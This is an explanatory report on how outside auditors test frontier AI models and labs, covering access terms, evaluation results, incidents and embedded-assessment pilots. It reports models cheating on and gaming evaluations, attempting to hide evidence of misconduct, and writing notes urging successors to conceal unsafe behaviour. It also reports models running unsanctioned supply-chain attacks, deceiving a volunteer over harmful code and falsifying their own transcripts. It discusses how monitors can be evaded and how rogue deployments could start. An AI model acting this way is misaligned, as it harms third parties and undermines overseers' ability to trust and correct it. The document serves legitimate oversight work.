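To check a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, an auditor should probably insist on access to the version without safeguards, because spending extra days recording the safeguarded model's refusals adds little. For a claim about honesty, access to the chain of thought matters more. If the developer denies any of the access requested, the auditor should ask for the right to state in the published report what was withheld.

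### The record for 2025

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute used company documents and a survey to record the external testing of one model from each of eight developers. The one-week figure for Anthropic comes from Charnock and colleagues.

| Developer and model | External testers | Version and safeguards | Longest window | Storage of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AISI, Apollo Research | Pre-release snapshots; safeguards not stated | One week | None |
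| OpenAI, GPT-5 | METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio, CAISI, UK AISI and four others | Early checkpoints and launch candidates; filters on, filters off, and helpful-only | Two to three weeks | None on request, if technically feasible |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Unnamed organisations | A preview version; filters off | Three to five weeks | None, unless agreed |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Unnamed organisations | Helpful-only or base model; final tests on the released version | More than five weeks | None |
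| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | China Academy of Information and Communications Technology | Helpful-only or base model | Not stated | None |
| Meta, Llama 4 | None recorded | | | |
| DeepSeek, R1 | None recorded | | | |
| Alibaba, Qwen3-Max | None recorded | | | |

(A base model is one that has not yet had the training that turns it into an assistant.)

xAI and Z.ai appear the most generous, but both entries rest on the companies' own survey answers. xAI named no tester who could confirm its account. Z.ai's tester belongs to China's industry ministry, though Z.ai says that evaluators face no query limits and may publish without its approval once a model is out. OpenAI's two to three weeks are easier to trust because METR published a full report. Google's testers chose their own methods, but Google's staff rated how serious the findings were and wrote the reports.

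None of the eight entries mentions fine-tuning by outsiders. OpenAI says that METR and Apollo have used reasoning traces in its evaluations since GPT-5. The tests of GPT-5 ended after OpenAI had put the model into broad use inside the company, whereas xAI and Z.ai say their tests ended before broad internal use began.

The institute found no mention of external tests for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba, which does not prove that there were none. METR tested models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family in 2025 without the companies' involvement, but only after the models' release, too late to affect the decision to release them.

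### The record since then

Auditors have published several newer results, mostly about models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Some did not involve running a model; METR (2026), for example, reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes AISI's access to GPT-6 Astra.

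| Model | External auditor | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | A pre-release snapshot, for tests of misalignment |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February and March 2026 | METR | The unredacted sabotage report |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | The final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | AISI | The model before release, with cyber classifiers off |
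| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | SecureBio | Four business days |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | METR | An evaluation in partnership with Anthropic |

By June 2026, OpenAI was giving METR more specific access, including a guide to setting up Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR did not state in its report how many days of access it had, so it is hard to tell whether auditors now get more time.

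Google, Meta and xAI are missing from the table, but their newer models may still have been tested. For example, AISI expanded its cooperation with Google DeepMind in December 2025. AISI has also tested newer Chinese models, including GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and examined Kimi K3 jointly with CAISI. Because GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro are open-weight models, an institute can test them without an invitation after they are released.

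### METR's three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was difficult to measure because the model often cheated, either by exploiting flaws in the test environment or by using strategies that the task ruled out. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic harness. The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored the attempts in which GPT-5.6 Sol cheated.

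| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Not stated |

All three treatments have drawbacks. Counting cheating attempts as failures may understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to finish the task honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving them out removes all the data on several long tasks, which explains the very wide interval. METR does not consider any of the figures robust.

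Cheating had distorted earlier results much less than those for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI, METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours, which fell to about 6 after people reviewed the successes. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the highest figure is at least 23 times the lowest. Other auditors also encounter cheating. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI tested tried to cheat at least sometimes on its cyber evaluations.

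METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, based partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but because METR's own measurement had failed, it relied in part on the developer's results. An auditor in this position should ask for the transcripts behind the developer's scores.

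OpenAI had also told METR about incidents inside the company, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misconduct. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported such behaviour, because this suggested the company would catch worse behaviour too. But if a later model appears to misbehave less, it may have learned to avoid detection. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that Apollo Research, which also had early access, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 did. It might recognise fewer tests, or it might write about them less. METR thinks a traditional pre-deployment evaluation cannot establish whether models are learning to evade monitoring, because that requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

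### AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra without classifiers

The important permission for AISI was to switch off GPT-6 Astra's cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking. AISI ran the model in a simulation with no live systems and looked for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people rely on. These attacks were outside the scope of the task, but Help Net Security reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5.

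Testing with the classifiers off showed that the newer model went beyond its task in this way more than four times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. That matters if the classifiers fail or if the company runs the model without them, as OpenAI had done with its models in the internal evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

Not every attack behind the 29.2 per cent figure was plain disobedience. GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. But the model still occasionally carried out complete attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to make the limits explicit.

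According to AISI, the main limitation is that the model may have recognised the simulation and behaved differently as a result. The figure is therefore not an estimate of how often customers would see such behaviour, especially since OpenAI's standard safeguards aim to block it. The comparison between models is somewhat more reliable than the rate, provided the models are about equally good at recognising a simulation.

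### How developers keep auditors out

A developer can choose not to invite any outside auditors before release. If the model is open-weight, outsiders can still run their own tests after release, but by then people have downloaded the weights and the developer cannot recall them. If the model is closed, outsiders can test only the public product.

A short access window can rule out whole kinds of test. In AISI's hardest network simulation, GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Unless rate limits allow parallel runs, an auditor with four days could complete only two runs of that length, with about eleven hours left to study them. Some of the work can be separated from the launch schedule. OpenAI says that in May 2025 AISI began testing the company's safeguards against biological misuse as an ongoing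 project not tied to a single release.

The developer may also provide an early model or one with safeguards, which can score misleadingly low. The developer may not intend to mislead, since testing early leaves more time for repairs. The auditor can ask for a list of later changes and the chance to repeat the most important tests on the final version.

If a company's policy requires external tests only before a full release, it can also label a public release a "preview" and have outsiders test the model later, although users can misuse a preview just as easily. Companies can still give auditors access to a preview, and AISI published an evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Requiring the audit before anyone outside the company (other than the auditors) uses the model would remove the ambiguity.

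Terms of service can hinder researchers who have no agreement with the developer, because rules against misuse can also forbid the prompts that a safety test needs. In March 2024, more than 100 AI researchers signed an open letter about this to companies including OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, Google and Midjourney. They feared that the companies would close their accounts or sue them, according to Mezha's *Провідні дослідники штучного інтелекту вважають, що OpenAI, Meta та інші великі компанії*, a Ukrainian report on a Washington Post story.

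The letter called for a legal and technical safe harbour, under which a company would promise not to sue people or suspend their accounts for testing its products in good faith. An attacker might pose as a researcher, so the company would need some way to check testers' identities. A safe harbour would cover only products that researchers can already use, so it would help them check a developer's claims after release but would not give them access before it.

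### When a test reaches real systems

In July 2026, external tests affected real people and organisations, which gave developers a much better reason to refuse access than the fear of a leak. AISI had run a cyber challenge 122 times with seven models, allowing internet access and turning off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure what the models could do at their best. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 10 runs in which models took unsanctioned action outside the simulation. Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so in 9 of 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. In the most serious case, an agent tried to deceive a volunteer into accepting harmful code for a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

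AISI accepted much of the blame. It had not told the agents how they could use the internet, and in some runs an error in the instructions made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules. No one was monitoring the evaluation as it ran. AISI noticed the behaviour only three days after it began, when its general security system detected unusual data transfers. AISI then contained the incident within about an hour.

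Around the same time, Irregular, a company that tests models for cyber risks, reported a separate incident to OpenAI. Irregular had meant to keep its test environment offline, but a configuration error connected it to the internet. A fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, and an OpenAI model broke into the real site, according to OpenAI (2026). Irregular paused its evaluations.

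Anthropic disclosed on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cyber evaluations. OpenAI had announced a milder step on 4 August, when it promised to review how it handles outside tests, including monitoring, requests for internet access or weaker safeguards, conditions for stopping a test, and how quickly testers report incidents. Reporting speed mattered in practice because AISI discovered its incident on 28 July but, by OpenAI's account, told the company on 3 August.

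A temporary halt was defensible because the people the agents targeted had never agreed to take part, and AISI itself says that in several cases the agents failed only because people were vigilant. But keeping auditors out would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which began in OpenAI's own evaluation. A long halt would have blocked tests like AISI's simulation of GPT-6 Astra, which looked for the same kind of behaviour without exposing anyone to it. Restricting the test environment addresses the danger more directly than banning outside testers.

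AISI has since adopted such restrictions. It now requires a specific justification for internet access, and it said it was introducing monitoring that can block an agent during a test. On 1 October, AISI published an update on its security changes and the remaining work.

OpenAI's external cyber testing seems to have resumed quickly, if it stopped at all. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra with the classifiers off before the model's September release. This testing probably took place in August, since AISI credits information from earlier incidents. Irregular has also published results for the model in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. For Anthropic, METR's report on Claude Opus 5.5 shows that other external testing was under way by 22 September, but it is unclear when outside cyber evaluations resumed.

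On 1 December, AISI reported another test with safeguards disabled, this time on a simulated company network with strong defences. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. AISI had again made a configuration error, which gave the models more access to the network than intended. This time the models had no internet access, so the error made the results harder to interpret but put no one outside the test at risk.

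## Working inside the company during training and internal use

By the time outside testers receive a nearly finished model, the developer's staff may already be using it. OpenAI deployed GPT-5 widely inside the company before its outside testers had finished. A pre-release test comes too late to affect that use, and it misses most of what happened during training.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages in a model's life. In the research stage, the company trains and tests the model in sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments. During internal deployment, employees use the model for practical work, and external deployment makes it available more widely. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage, and it relies on different protections at each stage. Early on, it can't trust the model's alignment (whether the model does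 what its developers intend), so it depends more on sandboxes and on monitoring the model's reasoning and actions. A test of the finished product can't show whether the research sandboxes work, because customers never use them.

### What the finished model doesn't reveal

Developers train their models partly by reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader gives a high score to an attempt that cheated, the model becomes more likely to cheat. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions joint work with OpenAI in which models increasingly favoured the grader's preferences over users' instructions during RL. An auditor who has only the final checkpoint can at most establish that such a tendency exists, but one who has a series of checkpoints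 from training can find out when it began, and may learn why from the reward records.

While training GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI found that the model had started writing notes telling its successors to conceal mistakes and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Someone who tests only the finished model could easily miss this.

Monitoring records can also mislead auditors, because alarms can become rarer when the monitor misses more misbehaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves in 4 per cent of its attempts and the monitor catches half of these cases, so that 2 per cent of attempts raise an alarm. Later in training, only 0.2 per cent do. The model may now misbehave a tenth as often, or it may misbehave as often as before while the monitor catches only one case in twenty. To find out which, an auditor has to read attempts that raised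 no alarm and needs to know whether the company ever penalised the model for reasoning openly about cheating.

In *All Science Papers*, Apollo Research argues that outside assessments of training runs should be a standard part of AI safety. It thinks testing the final checkpoint will not be enough to assess scheming. Apollo plans to assess training runs itself, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but developers' own findings, such as the one about GPT-5.6 Sol, support it.

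Training data can also help auditors interpret a good test result. If a model accepts being shut down in a test, it may accept this generally, or the developer may have trained it on that kind of test. John Steidley of Palisade Research has said that only deep access to a company's data and records can show which explanation is right, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*.

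### What an auditor needs during internal use

OpenAI says it now monitors all internal deployments in which a model uses tools. An auditor can't confirm this from the monitoring records, because an unmonitored session leaves no entry in them. The auditor needs a second source, such as the servers' records of computing use. If the servers recorded a million agent sessions and the monitoring system recorded 980,000, 20,000 were not monitored, and the auditor has to find out who ran them.

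The auditor needs full transcripts of the sessions the company recorded, including the agent's reasoning and every command it ran. A summary of flagged incidents covers only what the company's own monitor detected. The auditor should also be able to search all the transcripts, since a random sample will probably miss rare events.

Access to source code matters most when an auditor wants to test a developer's AI monitoring system. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI systems, each sent a researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. They worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises, and had an escort on site.

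METR's *Updates* reports that the pair found a number of new vulnerabilities. Earlier in the year, a METR staff member had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and also found several. Both exercises revealed new flaws even though they were short and involved only one or two people, which is good evidence that this kind of access is useful. It is weaker evidence about how dangerous the companies' agents are, because a skilled person finding a gap doesn't show that an agent would use it.

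Internal messages and private conversations can reveal what staff knew and what they did about it. For example, a transcript may show that an agent got around a restriction, and messages can show that an engineer reported it the next day and a manager decided to carry on. In an NPR story that Boise State Public Radio republished, Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale said that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots. Employees also speak more freely when their manager isn't in the room. But they can be mistaken or know only part of the story, so an auditor should look for a record that confirms what they say, which is much easier with access to the messages.

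### What METR proposes

METR published three proposals in 2026 for assessing the risk that people lose control of AI, covering alignment, control and the acceleration of AI research. METR wants developers to work with it to produce the evidence and make it public.

The alignment proposal covers a developer's internal incidents and whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment. METR cited the Hugging Face break-in as an example of an incident to analyse. According to Mother Jones, METR said in October that outside researchers would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions has, including the training code and the company's simulation tools. With this access, an auditor could rerun part of the training without a penalty that may have taught the model to hide its reasoning, then compare the two versions. An auditor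 with only the transcripts could suspect that the penalty had this effect but would struggle to prove it.

The control proposal is to test whether a developer's internal agents could do serious harm without being caught. An auditor can do this without knowing whether the agents would try to do harm, by playing the part of a hostile agent and recording what the monitors miss. Suppose that a harmful plan takes ten steps and the monitor has a 20 per cent chance of catching each one. If the chances are independent, the whole plan escapes notice about 11 per cent of the time (0.8^10 ≈ 0.107). In practice they may not be independent, because a single flaw that hides an agent's actions from the monitor could defeat all ten checks at once. The auditor therefore has to look for such flaws in the code as well as measure the average detection rate.

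METR's acceleration proposal concerns how much AI is speeding up the growth of AI capabilities inside the company. The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of this. If programming took 40 per cent of a research project's time and AI makes it five times faster, the project now takes 68 per cent of its former time (0.6 + 0.4/5), so it is only about 1.5 times as fast. The gain is smaller if researchers have to wait for computing power to run their experiments. An auditor needs project histories and records of computing use, and has to ask staff which experiments they would have tried without AI.

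### METR's assessments of whole companies

In its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, METR tried out a broader kind of assessment that covered companies instead of individual models. METR intended to repeat it periodically, regardless of companies' release schedules. These details come from URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a machine-written summary, so they need checking against METR's text before anyone relies on them.

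Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal model and answered a detailed questionnaire. METR concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, in which agents run outside the company's control. The agents did not have the means to make these deployments highly robust against a determined effort to shut them down.

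The second part of the finding is reassuring only if the company notices the rogue agents, so METR's tests of monitoring systems matter a great deal. METR also left the "indirect undermining of human control" out of the assessment, meaning AI behaviour that could make a later takeover easier without directly seizing power. An auditor who relies on a questionnaire can compare the answers with one another and with the model's behaviour, but is unlikely to discover an incident that a company chose to leave out.

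In its most recent work on acceleration, published on 5 November, METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Anthropic was using AI to speed up model development significantly, according to the NPR story on Boise State Public Radio. This worried people who fear recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more powerful successors on their own, and some called for new regulation.

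In May, METR had reviewed the same section of Anthropic's February report. Regular reviews like these make it harder for a company to change its definitions unnoticed. Still, any figure for acceleration depends on how fast the same staff would have worked without AI, which nobody can observe directly. An auditor could compare similar projects from before and after the company adopted the tools, or ask some teams to work without them for a while. Both methods require the company's help, and the second would take time that the company may not want to give up.

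### The promises of September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged that the company would embed independent evaluators and give them employee-level access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded the same day by promising "employee-like access" at OpenAI.

Neither phrase is precise. Employees of a large company can't usually open every file, and a salesperson's access would be of little use to someone auditing a training run. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, published six days later, was more specific. Its signatories want embedded evaluators to have the same access to relevant systems, data, tools and physical spaces as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, with exceptions only to protect sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

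This is one of five minimum conditions in the letter. The others cover the evaluators' independence, the range of organisations involved, openness about methods and terms, and protection from retaliation. The signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and people from METR and Transluce, who would benefit from better access. They signed in a personal capacity. Their interest doesn't make the conditions unreasonable, but it matters when the letter is used as a neutral standard.

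### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and set out protocols for matters such as disputes, conversations with employees and publication. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of an individual agreement. The blogger thezvi provides further terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quoting OpenAI's and Apollo's announcements at length.

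| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Four months | Not stated | Six weeks from early December | Not stated |
| Staff | Six people | Not stated | A team that OpenAI must approve | Interpretability researchers |
| Systems | Selected models and checkpoints; relevant code and training data; RL attempts with rewards; monitoring systems and flagged behaviour | Checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records from one RL run | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; raw chain of thought; selected alignment tests; past transcripts; safety documents | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
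| Contact with employees | Staff whom OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest others | Not stated | Researchers whom OpenAI approves | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| Payment | Not stated | None | None; OpenAI pays for computing and provides devices and workspace | Not stated |
| Publication | Two reports, which OpenAI may ask to redact | Not stated | One report, which OpenAI may ask to redact; no results about internal-only models | Lessons and findings as the work progresses |
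| Appeal | OpenAI's general procedure for disputes | OpenAI's general procedure for disputes | OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee | OpenAI's general procedure for disputes |

Apollo has the most ambitious task, which is to examine four claims about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine its own or its successors' alignment or the controls on them. The claims are that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that no model has attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The last claim is especially important because if a model can plan subversion without leaving signs in its reasoning, internal-use transcripts that show no subversion are much weaker evidence that none occurred.

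Apollo's first report will cover training, and its second will cover the other three claims. According to UA.News, OpenAI can withhold information if providing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it just because it is unflattering. Outsiders will find it hard to tell these motives apart because training data, for example, is almost always valuable intellectual property.

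Apollo can publish something it learned in conversation with an employee only if it can establish the fact independently or if OpenAI provides an attestation, a formal statement that the information is true. For example, if an engineer says the company turned off a monitor for a week, Apollo can publish this if it has the monitor's logs and they confirm it. Without the logs, it has to ask OpenAI. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Some rule of this kind is sensible, since an employee may have misunderstood what happened. But it gives OpenAI the most control where there is the least written evidence, and the assessors' lack of access to Slack makes independent confirmation harder.

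METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run to date, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. It can set its own priorities and design its own experiments within that run, which is valuable. But the task is narrower than METR's proposal, which, as OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote, was for a broad survey of misalignment. A failure that arose in another run, or only after employees began using the model, could fall outside the assessment. OpenAI and METR have provisionally agreed on a second, broader assessment of monitoring, but they had not settled its scope when OpenAI announced the pilots.

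Transluce will assess OpenAI's alignment tests, including how well they detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming the grader). This could be an efficient use of six weeks, because a flaw in a test affects the results for every model the company runs it on. Transluce can request more access during the pilot and will report publicly what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions.

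The most serious restriction in the Transluce agreement is the ban on publishing results about internal-only models. The pilot gives outsiders a rare look at a model that only OpenAI's staff use, but the public won't learn what they find. The Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, will receive the complete findings, so OpenAI's management can't hide a serious problem the auditors find from its overseers. A future auditor should at least ask for the ban to end when the company releases the model. Otherwise, the two sides could disagree about whether the auditor can then publish its earlier results.

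Goodfire's work is the least like an audit. Its researchers will use the company's interpretability software to monitor OpenAI's training runs and fix undesired behaviour. According to thezvi, who thinks the arrangement looks like contract work, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it shouldn't count towards independent oversight unless Goodfire also publishes conclusions that OpenAI can't control.

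### The agreements and the five conditions

Anthropic's agreement with METR, which gave six METR researchers access in October, is closer to the promises made in September. The table compares this agreement and OpenAI's pilots with the Forum's conditions. It also includes Anthropic's work with Accenture's Faculty.

| Condition in the open letter | OpenAI's pilots | Anthropic's programme |
|---|---|---|
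| Independent evaluators with full editorial control, no other significant business with the company, and no reward that depends on findings | METR and Transluce take no payment. Apollo hopes to sell monitoring products to frontier companies. Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers. | METR takes no payment. Accenture has a separate arrangement to promote Anthropic's tools. |
| Several organisations covering a range of risks, free to explain how their conclusions differ | Four organisations, all working on alignment, monitoring or model internals | METR and Accenture |
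| Openness about methods, findings, access and terms; unfiltered contact with the board; brief redactions on limited grounds | Apollo and Transluce can describe the limits on their work. Transluce can go directly to a board committee. OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact any non-public information. | Anthropic has no veto and can require redactions only in categories fixed in advance. METR can say whether it thinks a redaction was justified. |
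| Protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding | None among the terms that Transluce published | Not stated |
| The access of highly privileged employees, including private conversations with staff | Selected models, records and staff; no internal Slack | Company computers, office space and internal tools, but no customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture |

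Anthropic excludes more than the letter allows. The letter makes an exception for customer data but not for legal advice or model architecture. Excluding architecture probably does little harm to an assessment of misbehaving agents. Legal privilege could matter more after an incident, because a company that routes its internal investigation through its lawyers may be able to keep the results from the auditor. METR should ask for the underlying facts and logs even when it can't see the lawyers' analysis of them.

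Faculty's main problem is independence. An Accenture auditor who writes a damaging report could make Anthropic's products harder for Accenture colleagues to promote. Accenture could reduce the problem by separating the two teams and publishing the terms of both arrangements. But Faculty appears unable to meet the letter's first condition as long as the companies have other significant business together. Anyone judging Faculty's work should also ask for the same details that Transluce has published about access, payment and redactions.

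The protection from retaliation is easy to overlook because it has no effect until an audit goes badly for the company. A developer can retaliate by choosing a different auditor next time, without suing anyone. METR can take that risk more easily than most auditors because it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. A smaller organisation that depends on developers for its income would find it harder to publish a finding that might lose it the next contract.

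### Whether OpenAI has kept its promise

The access that OpenAI gave in November falls well short of what Altman promised. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Von Arx has the impression that only two of the four organisations can really talk to employees. thezvi welcomes the pilots and considers the organisations credible, but points out that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Mother Jones also objects to OpenAI setting different terms for each assessor.

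Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI recently dismissed, saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access and scope during the week he left. He asked colleagues why they were having these conversations at all when Altman had already committed the company. According to thezvi, all three researchers think the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to. They have a personal dispute with the company, but they had also been closely involved in the outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in and knew from the inside how such work operates.

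In its defence, OpenAI says that embedded assessment has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models" its researchers use. OpenAI also has a real security concern. AI companies worry that embedded staff could take proprietary information to rivals, and attackers also target auditors. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

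There is some evidence that OpenAI's terms are improving. In contract extracts from November 2025, an auditor needed OpenAI's written approval to publish. In the monitoring exercise of July and August 2026, METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary of their 61-page report and could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions. Apollo and Transluce can now explain publicly how redactions affect their conclusions. OpenAI and Transluce also intend to run a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027, with access to more models and to information on how test results influence release decisions.

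The lack of an agreed standard is a weaker excuse. By November, OpenAI had the Forum's conditions and METR's proposals to work from, and Transluce was already planning to document its working conditions under the Forum's AEF-1 standard. Security can explain why assessors have to use OpenAI's devices on its premises, but not why they need company approval to talk in confidence to an employee who already knows the information. If OpenAI wants to show that the pilots are a first step, it could extend METR's assessment beyond one training run and give assessors access to the Slack channels where staff discuss incidents.

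### Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

NPR reports that Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) signed the White House accord in September, pledging to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". NPR does not list Microsoft among the signatories, but according to the AI Evaluator Forum, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has called for embedding outside evaluators, as have Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk.

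Some of these companies have already given METR limited access. Google DeepMind and Meta took part in the Frontier Risk Report, and xAI has provided model access and tokens. But a company can do this without letting an auditor into its offices or records, and it could satisfy the accord's wording with an ordinary pre-release test. Kumari reported in mid-November, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic still did much of their safety testing themselves. Evidence of an embedded programme would be a named auditor, a start date, a list of internal systems the auditor can use, and a right to publish.

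## How developers hinder an audit under way

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is probably the best public record of how an audit can run into trouble once the auditors are inside the company. It describes the terms, delays and gaps that three outside researchers faced at OpenAI's offices while investigating the Hugging Face break-in. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked under contract to METR. OpenAI did not pay METR but gave it free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 by the researchers' estimate. The researchers also praise OpenAI's cooperation, and haste or the volume of data explains some of what hindered them.

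### Incomplete and late records

An auditor who sees only the records a developer picked can reach a wrong conclusion even if every record is genuine. Late records have a similar effect because the auditor does not have time to read them.

OpenAI had planned for two days, but the work took six, spread over three visits, largely because the researchers kept pointing out gaps in the data. They worked with transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and with entries from the agents' shared message board.

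| Visit | Records | The researchers' view of them |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 selected transcripts and 150,000 board entries; later about 200 more transcripts and, late on the final day, all 1.2 million entries | Too uncertain for confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so transcripts and 1.2 million entries | The transcripts covered only a minority of the agents' activity in the attack |
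| 15–16 August | 1,196 transcripts found by a simple search, most of them new | The full set covered a bit over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board |

Between the first two visits, METR sent OpenAI a detailed request for broader data. It offered to carry on without the data if it could describe the gaps, and OpenAI chose that option because collecting everything would have taken much longer.

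To measure the gap, the researchers then drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the researchers could trace only three. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six, then ran a similar test on about 300 messages and estimated the coverage at roughly 30 per cent. The sample of 15 is small, but even with six traced, the true share is probably below about 70 per cent (the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval). On the third visit, the researchers traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action and six more to an agent in the set.

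The fuller records changed the findings. The researchers learned only on the third visit that some agents, at least 96, had falsified parts of their own transcripts.

OpenAI's conduct looks more like haste than concealment. Its own investigation was still under way, and its larger test confirmed the auditors' complaint. But the auditors could run their test only because they had a second set of records to compare with the transcripts. An auditor should ask for a second set at the start, such as server logs to compare with a list of incidents. The contract can also let the auditor write the search that selects the records, and the time allowed for the audit can begin on the day the records arrive.

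#### Reading the records with AI agents

Most of the transcripts were extremely long, often many millions of tokens. The researchers analysed them with AI agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and produced well over a thousand pages. One agent missed a large amount of data when it made a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. According to Mother Jones, Greenblatt wrote on X that the output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. The researchers also ran 12 searches of the final set of transcripts for particular kinds of behaviour, but they didn't have time to read much of the analysis from three of them.

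METR used GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis, although the model belongs to the audited company and about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on it. METR did not catch it lying but could not rule out that its analysis was misleading. A future auditor could have another developer's model repeat part of the analysis. If that model is open-weight, the audited company could run it on its own servers so that the transcripts stay on the premises.

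METR says the investigation would have been infeasible in the time available without AI help. OpenAI made that help much more useful by raising the researchers' usage limit for the model from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. It also switched off the cyber classifiers that had been hindering the work.

### Narrowed scope

A developer can answer every audit question fully and still keep the most awkward subject out of the audit. On 29 July, OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions about events between 26 June and 13 July. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI added the seventh, about whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour.

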